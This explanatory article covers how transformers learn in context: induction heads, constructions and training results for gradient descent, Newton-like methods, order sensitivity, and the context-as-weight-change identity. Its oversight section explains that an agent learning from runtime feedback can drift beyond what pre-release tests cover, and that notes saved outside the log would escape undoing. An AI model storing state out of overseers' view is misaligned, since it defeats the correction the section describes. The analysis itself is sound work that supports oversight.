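# Which learning algorithms transformers run in context, and whether it matters for oversight

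## What does it mean for a transformer to run a learning algorithm in context?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Its behavior depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally freeze the weights once training ends, but a frozen transformer can still get better at a task during use as examples, corrections and results accumulate in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means a change in a model's predictions or actions that comes from its input while its weights stay fixed.

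*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat*, then ends with *chien*. The two pairs are enough for a language model to complete it with *dog*, even though the prompt never mentions French or translation.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside a transformer when it learns in context. Like an ordinary learning procedure, such as fitting a line to data, it takes in examples and returns answers for new cases. Internally, it may be carrying out a procedure that a statistician would recognize, or it may be doing something cruder that happens to give good answers.

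### From prompt to prediction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, up through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part reads the running vector and adds its own result to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write this as

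h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the running vectors after layer l. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. One trip from the bottom of the stack to the top is a forward pass. At the top, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

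Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a query (roughly, what to look for), a key (what a search can match on) and a value (what to pass along if the match is good). It scores the current position's query against the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and adds the sum of the values weighted by those proportions to the current position's stream. The network's weights fix how a head computes queries, keys and values, but which positions it attends to also depends on the prompt.

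Elhage and colleagues found two heads that work together on inputs like A B C A B in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token one position forward, so the position that holds C also holds a record that B came just before it. At the final B, a head in the second layer (an "induction head") uses that record to attend to C and raises the probability that C comes next. Given A B D A B, the same network predicts D, with no change to its weights. Barez and colleagues report that removing induction heads from the attention-only model damages its in-context learning, though the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models with MLPs.

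Copying whatever followed last time is learning only in a limited sense, but the same arrangement also allows more substantial learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the examples in a prompt as temporary training data and the forward pass as a procedure that learns from them. This procedure changes only the running vectors, not the model's weights.

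### Two kinds of model

Most of the precise evidence comes from purpose-trained transformers, which are usually small and trained directly on many instances of one task family. Garg and colleagues built what became the standard example, a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters that was never trained on text. For each training prompt, they drew a random list *w* of 20 numbers and some random inputs *x*, and computed each output as the dot product of *w* and *x*. They trained the network to predict each output from its input and the earlier input-output pairs. Because every prompt had its own *w*, the network could do well only by inferring *w*, or something just as useful, from the examples in that prompt.

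A language model, by contrast, is a transformer that developers pretrain to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and act. Its ability to learn from examples emerges from predicting text rather than from training on endless regression problems in a fixed format. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the two abilities differ so much that using the same name for both is misleading. The purpose-trained model is tested on the same narrow family of tasks it was trained on, in the same format of a run of pairs followed by a query. Text has no such constant structure, so a mechanism that helps across millions of regression prompts may never help with text. A language model may also simply recognize a task it met many times in training, such as French-to-English translation, which is a resource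 the small model lacks.

Small models are still worth studying because researchers can write down the right computation for their tasks. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) points out that a purpose-trained model's training task specifies an algorithmic problem, so researchers can compare the mechanism they find with the computation the problem requires. They have no comparable standard for a task like responding sensibly to an error message. A result from a small model is good evidence about what the architecture can do and what training can produce, but it is only a hypothesis about language models until someone tests it on one.

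### Learning from reward

Regression examples include the right answers, but an agent often gets only a score for what it does. Reinforcement learning provides the terms for this situation. Suppose a software agent is repairing a program. The *state* is the situation it faces, here the current code and the latest test output. The agent takes an *action*, such as an edit, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result (say, how many tests pass). Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total future reward expected from that state under the policy, usually with later rewards discounted (counted for less). An edit that leaves the repair half finished can receive a low reward and still lead to a state with high value.

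A *bandit* is a simplified version in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. For example, an agent might repeatedly choose among three search tools of uncertain reliability. It has to use some choices to find out which tool is good, rather than using them all on the tool that looks best so far.

In in-context reinforcement learning, an agent's behavior improves in response to rewards recorded in its input, without the weight changes that conventional reinforcement learning uses. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent as drawing its action from π(· | S, C), where S is the current state and C is the context, such as the history of earlier states, actions and rewards. The function π is fixed, but C keeps growing. A common hypothesis is that the forward pass runs some reinforcement learning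 algorithm on C. The survey also raises a more modest possibility about early systems, that the network works out which of its training tasks the new one resembles and then acts as if it were facing that one. In either case, scores could rise as the history grows.

The main candidate accounts, for reward and for plain examples, are these:

- Gradient descent: the layers adjust a small implicit model, step by step, in the direction that most reduces its error on the examples.
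- Bayesian inference: the network combines how plausible each hypothesis about the task was beforehand with how well it fits the evidence, which yields a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence.
- Posterior sampling: the agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true.
- Temporal difference learning: the network adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, subtracts the value it expected, and uses the difference to correct its estimates.
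- Heuristics: simple rules, such as copying a pattern or repeating the last rewarded action, produce the behavior without any full model of the task.

### Four grades of evidence

Papers with similar titles can offer very different support for one of these accounts. It helps to sort the support into four grades: construction, training result, output match and intervention.

A construction is a set of weights, written by hand, that would make a transformer implement a given algorithm. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives one for least squares, the standard method of fitting a line by minimizing the squared errors. Its transformer uses a simplified form of attention and computes the answer from the exact formula. This shows that the architecture can express the algorithm, but not that training ever produces such weights. *In-context learning of closed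 form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), which presents a similar construction, notes that five earlier works do not consider training. Shen and colleagues raise the same objection to some bold claims about language models, whose weights come from pretraining.

A training result shows that training finds such weights. The similar construction paper cites one such result, an analysis of an idealized training process in a simplified transformer, which ends with a network that learns linear functions in context. According to *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025), it is still unclear whether such findings carry over to standard transformers, even those trained on the same regression task. Language models are even further from the simplified setting.

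An output match shows that the model's answers agree with the algorithm's. The regression transformer of Garg and colleagues is the classic case. With 20 examples, enough for least squares to recover *w* exactly, its normalized squared error was 0.02, and with 40 examples the error fell to 0.0006. Memorization can't explain this accuracy, because the model was trained on 32 million values of *w*, and picking the best of them for each test would have given an error of about 0.2.

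Still, different procedures can give the same answers. On noise-free regression, solving the least-squares formula directly gives the same predictions as taking many small gradient steps from zero. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behavior may contain radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. A finding that a model performs like least squares also applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Garg and colleagues tried several unfamiliar kinds, including prompts with noisy examples and prompts whose queries came from a different region than the examples, and the model still performed fairly well. But *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports a conflicting experiment by Hill and colleagues, in which transformers trained on the same task failed once the prompt distribution shifted. Their behavior tracked statistical features of the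 training data, whereas least squares uses only the examples in the prompt.

In an intervention, researchers change the internal quantity that the algorithm is supposed to use and check whether the model's behavior changes as it would if the model were running that algorithm. A common method is patching, which means copying internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *In-Context Algebra* (2025), for example, measures how much such a patch changes the probability that the model assigns to the target answer.

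Finding a quantity inside a network does not establish that the network runs the algorithm that would compute it. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) gives an example in which small transformers were trained to report one digit of a number N written in base B, with D giving the digit's position. (For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15.) The textbook method divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. The networks got 99.83% of unseen number-and-base combinations right. A linear probe, meaning a simple readout fitted to the internal vectors, recovered the quotient from the input position holding D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Both results are what we would expect if the networks used the textbook method.

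Then they patched the route that runs from that position to the answer. Patching in values from a prompt with a different N or a different B never changed the answer, as it should have if the route carried the quotient. Patching from a prompt with a different D switched the output to that other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. So the route carried D and nothing else that affected the answer. The quotient was readable at that position, but the output wasn't getting it from there. Darade and Thorat also found much of the same information readable in untrained networks, which is a good reason to be suspicious of probes on their own.

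Interventions also have limits, because each one tests a particular pathway in a particular model. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit (an identified set of components that work together) typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a model's behavior, and they warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found that changing a model's internal state at one position, which does locate stored facts, fails for a task the model has picked up from examples. Such failures are hard to interpret, because the researcher may have targeted the wrong quantity, or the right one may be stored in many places at once.

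### What a system computes, and how

Some of the accounts only appear to disagree. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. Marr's example was a cash register. A shopper who knows that it does addition can predict that the order of the items won't affect the total, without knowing how the machine represents digits and carries them.

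A description of the first kind can be useful even when it's only roughly true. Ku and colleagues argue that knowing the ideal Bayesian solution makes a system easier to understand even if the system only approximates it, and that its deviations show what needs explaining. They also give an example of predicting a model's behavior without examining its internals. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29.

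Calling a transformer "Bayesian" is often a claim about what it computes, while saying it runs "gradient descent" is usually a claim about how. Both could be true of the same network. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to connect them in roughly this way, with inference that a deep transformer carries out incrementally across its layers. The two kinds of claim need different evidence. Matching outputs can support a claim about what a model computes, at least on the prompts tested. A claim about how it does so requires an intervention, as well as limits on what counts as a match between network and algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues that only some mappings from a system to an algorithm can help explain behavior nobody has yet observed, including how the system adapts in new contexts.

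### Oversight of a system that changes as it works

Oversight means testing, monitoring and correcting an agent. Much of the testing happens before release, when evaluators run the agent on inputs they have chosen and infer how it will behave later. If the agent learns in context, these tests measure its behavior in the contexts the evaluators supplied. Once deployed, the agent reads runtime feedback, including rewards, error messages, test results and human reactions, so a few hours into a job its context differs from any the evaluators wrote.

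Barez and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which developers keep updating a model's weights after release, so that old test results describe an earlier version. With in-context learning, the deployed weights are identical to the tested ones, but the agent could still be acting differently. Everything that changed is in the input, so an overseer with a full log can read it, replay it to reproduce the behavior, or clear it to undo the change, provided that the agent hasn't saved notes somewhere else.

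The overseer can't test every context in advance. An agent that makes 30 pass-or-fail attempts at a task has more than a billion possible feedback histories, even ignoring the content of the error messages. Evaluators can test only a tiny sample of these. To predict behavior in the rest, they need a theory of how it varies with the history, and a correct account of the learning algorithm would provide one.

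## Do transformers perform gradient descent on the examples they are shown?

Some small transformers come very close to performing gradient descent. Researchers have written down weights that make an attention layer take one exact gradient step on the examples in its prompt, and training on regression problems produces nearly the same weights. Deeper networks trained on such problems learn a method that is faster than ordinary gradient descent. The evidence for language models is much weaker, and one exact mathematical result from 2025 is easily mistaken for proof that they perform gradient descent.

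### One attention layer, one gradient step

Gradient descent needs a loss to reduce. For N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model that predicts y as Wx, the usual choice is half the average squared error:

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

One step with step size η changes the weights by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

For a linear model, a step of gradient descent multiplies the error on each example by that example's input, averages the results, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction.

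Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the model has a single weight w that starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying them by the inputs gives −2 and −8, which average −5, so w goes up to 0.5. On the next step the errors are −1.5 and −3, and multiplying by the inputs gives −1.5 and −6, which average −3.75, so w goes up to 0.875. The prediction for an input of 3 goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.625, with each step closing a quarter of the remaining gap to the right answer, 6.

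A transformer with frozen weights cannot adjust them to fit the examples in its prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2023) shows that it can change the labels instead. If a gradient step changes a linear model's weights from W to W + ΔW, the error on an example becomes (W + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ, which equals Wxᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ). Subtracting ΔWxᵢ from every label therefore gives the same errors as adding ΔW to the weights.

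Their construction uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax (the function that converts attention scores into proportions) and multiplies each value by its raw score. Each example is one token that holds x and y stacked together. The key, query, value and projection matrices are

W_K = W_Q = [ I 0 ; 0 0 ]

W_V = [ 0 0 ; W₀ −I ]

P = (η/N) I

where a semicolon starts a new row, I is the identity matrix (which leaves a vector as it was), and W₀ is the starting weight. The key and the query both keep x and discard y. The value is (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), which is the current error on that example. The projection matrix P, which the head applies to the summed values, holds the step size. Putting these together, the layer changes token j to

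(xⱼ, yⱼ + (η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ · xⱼ)) = (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

This is exactly the label change that a gradient step requires. The query token starts as (x, −W₀x) and supplies no key or value. Its second slot ends up holding −(W₀ + ΔW)x, so flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction.

With the two examples above, the query token for an input of 3 starts as (3, 0). Its scores against the examples are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the values are −2 and −4. The weighted sum is −30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.05 gives −1.5. A second layer with the same matrices does the same to the leftovers:

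| | First example | Second example | Query | Prediction | Weight it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1.5) | (2, 3) | (3, −1.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| After two layers | (1, 1.125) | (2, 2.25) | (3, −2.625) | 2.625 | 0.875 |

The network handles only errors and similarities between inputs. It doesn't store the implied weight, but an observer can work it out from how much the labels have shrunk.

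That last fact also shows how the idea extends beyond straight lines. The layer moves the query's prediction by a sum of errors, each multiplied by the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ, which measures how similar the two inputs are. If an MLP m first transforms the inputs, the similarity becomes m(xᵢ) · m(xⱼ), a kernel. The layer then performs kernel gradient descent, so an error on one example corrects the predictions for inputs the MLP represents as similar. When von Oswald and colleagues tried this on sine waves, a trained MLP with one attention layer made nearly the same predictions as an MLP whose output layer they updated with one ordinary gradient step.

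### What training finds

To test whether training would find this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with 10 input numbers and 10 examples, and never repeated a problem. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent starting from zero weights, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 problems. The two had the same loss and made almost identical predictions.

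After a correction for scale (doubling one matrix and halving another leaves the output unchanged), the trained matrices visibly matched the hand-written ones. Averaging the trained and hand-written weights also gave a layer with the same loss. When test inputs were larger than any in training, the step size was too big for them, and the error rose sharply in the same way for both the trained layer and real gradient descent. This shared failure is much better evidence than matching answers on familiar problems, because a different algorithm with the same accuracy would not be expected to fail in the same places.

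Each token in this experiment held an input together with its label, which is unusually convenient. In a more ordinary format, where inputs and labels alternate, a two-layer network matched one gradient step rather than two. During training, just before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the neighboring token. The first layer seems to copy each label next to its input, and the second seems to take the gradient step. If so, the copying head in an induction circuit would carry out the first half of the procedure. The copying layer needed softmax, and attempts to train the network with linear attention alone failed.

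Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved part of this. For one linear attention layer and normally distributed inputs, they found the weights with the lowest possible training loss, and those weights carry out one step of *preconditioned* gradient descent. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix, so that the learner takes longer steps in some directions than in others. Here the step in direction i is

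1 / ( ((n+1)/n) λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ )

where n is the number of examples and λᵢ is the variance of the inputs in that direction. Directions in which the inputs vary little get longer steps, since the loss is shallow there and a plain gradient step would barely move. The second term holds the step back when examples are scarce. With 5 input numbers of variance 1, the step is about 0.77 for 20 examples and 0.45 for 5.

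Training fits this preconditioner to the kind of data the network usually sees. Because it is part of the frozen weights, it doesn't change with the prompt. Such a learner should do well on prompts that resemble its training data and be badly tuned for prompts whose inputs have a different spread, even if those prompts contain many examples.

For deeper linear networks, Ahn and colleagues proved only that weights taking a preconditioned gradient step at every layer are critical points of the loss, where training could stop. The proof doesn't rule out other weights with lower loss. When they trained three-layer networks on prompts of 20 examples, the weights ended up almost exactly in the preconditioned form. The trained matrices got no closer to plain gradient descent during training.

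von Oswald and colleagues had already seen deeper networks beat plain gradient descent. A network with K layers generally had a lower loss than K gradient steps. A variant they call GD++ fits much better. At each layer it also changes the inputs themselves, replacing each xⱼ with (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ, where the columns of X are the example inputs and γ is a number to be tuned. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. With a separate step size and γ for each of five layers, GD++ tracked the trained network almost perfectly. But here the evidence is mostly about outputs again, because the simple scale correction no longer brought the two sets of weights into line. With standard softmax attention the match was also looser.

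### Faster than gradient descent

Ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, can do better still. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained models with several textbook methods. The models' predictions matched least squares when the labels had no noise. When the labels were noisy, they matched ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights and so fits the data a little less closely. On the two examples above, least squares gives w = 2, while ridge with a penalty of 1 gives 10/6, or about 1.67. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though the fit wasn't good.

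Gradient descent can imitate ridge regression as well as least squares, because stopping early keeps the weights small, as a ridge penalty does. For example, a ridge penalty of about 6.4 gives the same 0.875 as two gradient steps. How the prediction improves from layer to layer could distinguish the methods.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, using the regression setup of Garg and colleagues. After training, they froze the network and fitted a new readout at every layer to get the best prediction available at each depth. They then found how many steps of a known algorithm best matched each layer's predictions.

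The iterative Newton method was a better match for the transformer. Least squares requires the inverse of the matrix S = XᵀX, where each row of X is now an example input. Newton's method starts with a rough guess M at that inverse and repeatedly replaces it with 2M − MSM. The weights are then M times Xᵀy. Newton's method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

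In the running example S is 5 and Xᵀy is 10. Starting from M = 0.05, Newton's method gives weights of 0.5, 0.875, 1.367, 1.800 and 1.980. Gradient descent gives the same first two values, but needs 4 steps to reach the third, 8 to reach the fourth and 16 to reach the fifth. Each Newton iteration doubles the number of gradient descent steps needed to reach the same weight.

Fu and colleagues found that between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match this progress, and some single layers achieved as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The last few layers essentially computed least squares.

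The gap was widest on lopsided data, where the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer still performed like 21 Newton iterations. The lopsided directions were redrawn for every prompt, so no fixed preconditioner of the kind Ahn and colleagues found in linear networks could have corrected for all of them, and the transformer had to work out the correction from the examples in each prompt.

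For these networks, the data rule out plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but they don't show that the network runs Newton's method in particular. BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, matches the layers equally well, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method by implicitly approximating the inverse. The "gradient descent" and "second-order method" accounts therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

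The method also has a weakness, because a freshly fitted readout may extract information from a layer that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, like the quotient in Darade and Thorat's arithmetic networks. Fu and colleagues do prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can carry out k Newton iterations, but their proof uses a simpler attention function than the trained model's and lets every position see the whole prompt.

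### Predicting a sequence

All of these networks trained on pairs with a marked question at the end. A language model instead trains by predicting every next item in a stream. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) used a setup closer to this. Its sequences came from simulated systems resembling physical ones, in which each state is a list of numbers and determines the next state by a rule that differs from sequence to sequence. The network learned only to predict the next state.

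Such a sequence contains its own training examples, because each state is an input and the state after it is the label. The hypothesis is that the network fits a matrix Φ to the pairs so far by reducing

Lₜ(Φ) = Σ ½ ‖sₜ′₊₁ − Φsₜ′‖²

summed over the earlier steps t′, and then applies Φ to the current state. (The "mesa-optimization" of the title is the name for an optimizer that arises inside a trained network.) One linear attention layer can again take a gradient step on this loss, provided that each token also holds the state before it.

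The input supplies only one state per token, so to meet that requirement the network would have to do the pairing itself, and it does. In trained models with seven softmax attention layers, a linear probe could recover the previous state almost perfectly from the first layer's output. On the simplest systems, it could recover little from further back. When the researchers hid part of each state, so that a good prediction needed several past observations, the probe could recover information from further back.

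The gradient account requires this pairing, but so would many other procedures, including a direct least-squares solution. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves a result about the gradient step itself in a narrower setting. A one-layer linear transformer trained on sequences learns to perform one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the distribution of the first item meets a certain condition. Recovering the true distribution of the sequences requires a stricter condition, so a network can learn to run the algorithm and still get the wrong answer from it.

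### From "some weights" to "these weights"

Simulated linear systems are very different from English text. *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, criticizes the first von Oswald paper for reading as if it were about models like GPT, when its experiments use small networks, usually with one layer, on toy regression problems.

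Shen and colleagues turn the complaint into two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, there *exist* transformer weights that make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that this equivalence holds for any weights produced by pretraining on text, and for any well-defined task. The constructions prove the first, and the regression experiments add only that training on regression alone can find such weights. Neither gives much support to the second, the one that matters for a deployed model. Shen and colleagues admit that the second hypothesis is very strong, and a version restricted to certain tasks might hold even if the universal one fails.

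The hand-written matrices don't look like those of a real language model. To match them at the dimensions of LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, but far fewer are close to zero in the real model. The hand-written projection matrix also contains the number of examples, which isn't fixed in advance for a language model. In another model, GPT-J, the ability to learn from examples held steady over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing.

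These are good reasons not to expect the exact matrices inside LLaMA, but they are only weak evidence against the algorithm. The matrices have many zeros because the construction keeps inputs and labels in separate slots of the vector. If the same information were spread across all the slots, as it usually is in trained networks, the same computation would use matrices with hardly any zeros. The construction by Fu and colleagues also contains the number of examples, but they note that the network could count the examples instead. The GPT-J result shows that many sets of weights support in-context learning, but they could all implement the same algorithm.

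### The argument from order

A more general argument doesn't depend on assumptions about the weights. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, shuffling the examples must affect both in the same way. Gradient descent as defined above is full-batch, meaning that it averages over all the examples before each step, so their order can't matter. But order does affect language models. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labeled news items in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied, so it isn't doing full-batch gradient descent.

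The argument is sound, and it rules out an exact equivalence. It is weaker against *online* gradient descent, which takes a step after each example and so can depend on their order. If the second example is changed to (2, 6), no single w fits both examples. With a step size of 0.1, online descent then ends at w = 1.32 if (1, 2) comes first and at 1.28 if (2, 6) comes first.

Shen and colleagues anticipate this reply. They compared LLaMA's sensitivity to example order with that of SGD and Adam, two common optimizers that depend on order, and found that in-context learning was still much more sensitive. But how much order matters in online descent depends heavily on the step size. If each step is just large enough to fit the latest example perfectly, a standard choice, the same two examples give w = 3 in one order and w = 2 in the other. The result is evidence against the optimizers and settings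 they tried, but excluding the whole family would take a wider search.

A language model's attention is causal, meaning that it never reaches later positions. If we stack two of the construction's gradient-step layers in a causal network, the first example's label is corrected without any information from the second. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 6), the stack predicts 3.765 for an input of 3 in one order and 3.735 in the other, while two full-batch steps would give 3.675. Von Oswald and colleagues note in their paper on sequences that stacking these layers under causal attention gives a biased algorithm, which they expect to be slower than real multi-step descent. So a network built entirely out of gradient steps would also fail the order test. The difference between the two orders is small in this example, and nothing suggests that it could account for all of LLaMA's sensitivity. Failing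 the test therefore rules out equivalence to full-batch gradient descent, but leaves open whether the layers do something gradient-like.

### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

The most direct test is to use the same examples first as a prompt and then as training data. Shen and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B on four standard language tasks, including sorting news by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They put between one and eight examples in the prompt and recorded the model's answers. Then they fine-tuned the model, training its weights on those examples, and asked the same questions with no examples in the prompt. Since the regression work suggests that only a small implicit model gets updated, they also tried training just one value matrix, in either a middle or a late layer.

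The two procedures differed on every measure. In-context learning was usually more accurate and improved faster as examples were added. Fine-tuning got 42% of the news items right with eight examples and 69% with 512. In-context learning roughly matched that 69% with far fewer examples. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting in the fine-tuned model and, possibly, to task recognition in the prompted one.

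They also compared the ten most likely tokens from each version. The lists from prompts with reordered examples overlapped more with each other than with the list from any fine-tuned model. This is poor evidence that in-context learning isn't gradient descent, because models fine-tuned at different rates and for different lengths of time also produced lists that mostly differed from one another. The accuracy gap is more convincing evidence.

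These results weaken the idea that giving a language model examples amounts to fine-tuning it. Dai and colleagues proposed this in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2023), reporting that prompted and fine-tuned models behave alike and describing in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Deutch, Magar and colleagues re-examined that kind of evidence in *In-context learning and gradient descent revisited* (2024). They found that untrained models, which can't learn in context, got similarity scores comparable to those of trained ones, so the scores evidently reflected something about the architecture. They also pointed out that a layer's computation in a forward pass depends only on the layers below it, while the gradient for its weights also depends on the layers above. A version of gradient descent modified to respect the forward pass's restriction resembled in-context learning more closely.

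LLaMA could still contain a small implicit model that is updated by something like gradient descent. Shen and colleagues say they couldn't search every subset of the weights for it, and there are far too many subsets for anyone to do so. Finding such a model would require a more specific proposal about where to look.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a certain change in the block's weights. The result is both appealing and problematic because it holds for any prompt and any network, trained or untrained.

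The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the token at which the model makes its prediction. Call the attention layer's output at that token a when x is alone, and a′ when the context comes before it. The next thing the block does is multiply this output by W, the first weight matrix of the MLP. With the context, then, the MLP starts from Wa′. We want a changed matrix W + ΔW that produces the same result from a alone, and this one does:

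ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖². Adding Wa leaves Wa′. The rest of the block receives the same input as before, so its output is the same. The formula works whenever a isn't zero.

For instance, let W be the row (3, 1), let a be (1, 0), and suppose the context changes a to a′ = (1, 2). Then Wa is 3 and Wa′ is 5. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), so the new row is (5, 1), and applying it to the old a also gives 5.

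The change has rank 1, meaning it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, which is about the simplest change a matrix can undergo. Of all the matrices that would satisfy the equation, it also has the smallest sum of squared entries.

Unlike earlier results of this kind, this one doesn't require linear attention or a particular prompt format. The proof uses only the attention layer's two outputs, not how the layer computed them, so it also covers softmax attention. Dherin and colleagues also extend the result to stacks of blocks with the residual connections that real transformers have, where the context becomes a low-rank change to a weight matrix plus a change to a vector of constants. When they tested this on a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs with the context matched the outputs with the changed weights to about one part in a million. Another 2025 paper from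 the same group, *Equivalence of context and parameter updates in modern transformer blocks* by Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, extends the equivalence to the block designs of more recent language models.

The network never computes ΔW or updates its weights. Dherin and colleagues state explicitly that the weight change describes an alternative calculation that would give the same output but never happens on the hardware. ΔW also differs from a fine-tuning update because it depends on x. The same examples correspond to a different ΔW for each token at which the model makes a prediction, whereas fine-tuning produces a single set of new weights that is used for every question.

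They then add the context one token at a time. Each new token alters the equivalent weights a little, so the prompt traces out a sequence W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and they show that every step in it has the form of a gradient descent update. If the story ended there it would be remarkable, since it would apply to every language model. But Dherin and colleagues themselves remark that *any* sequence of additive changes can be written this way. Say that the weights move from Wᵢ to Wᵢ + Gᵢ, for whatever reason. Define the loss for that step as

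Lᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW) / h

where h is the step size. This is a linear function of W, and its gradient is −Gᵢ/h everywhere. One gradient step on it therefore adds exactly Gᵢ.

The trick is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose the weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −2, with both new values drawn at random. With a step size of 1, the first move is gradient descent on the loss −5w, and the second is gradient descent on the loss 7w. Each loss could be identified only after seeing the move it was meant to explain, and the two losses push the weight in opposite directions.

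The identity would hold just as well for a network with random weights and gibberish as input, so it doesn't show that a language model reduces its error on the examples in its prompt, that successive steps serve a common objective, or that the model will improve as the context grows. Because the identity is compatible with any behavior, an evaluator can't use it to predict what a model will do.

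To show that a sequence of steps is learning, one has to fix the loss beforehand and then check whether the steps reduce it. Dherin and colleagues do this in two restricted cases. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, their sequence of steps becomes one full-batch gradient step on squared error, which reproduces the von Oswald construction. In a transformer trained on regression, they compared the equivalent weight changes with those from fine-tuning the MLP on the same examples with SGD. The two sets of changes reduced test loss at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence of gradient-like learning, but it comes from a network trained on regression, where there was already plenty of such evidence.

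Their last comparison shows that the identity can hold without attention, and even when the equivalent weight changes don't converge. They replaced attention with a recurrent layer, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, and trained the network on the same task. The identity still held exactly. As examples accumulated, the equivalent weight changes shrank steadily toward zero in the attention network but kept fluctuating in the recurrent one.

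## Do transformers update beliefs by Bayes' rule and act by posterior sampling?

Training pushes transformers toward Bayesian predictions, and ideal training would turn some of them into exact posterior samplers. Trained models fall short of both. In 2024, GPT-4 and several smaller or older language models violated a basic rule of Bayesian updating on simple lists of data. In 2026, small networks trained on bandits failed nearly every exact test of posterior sampling, even where they earned about as much reward as a real posterior sampler. The Bayesian description could still be useful, since a model can fail an exact test by a small margin.

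### A prior over kinds of text

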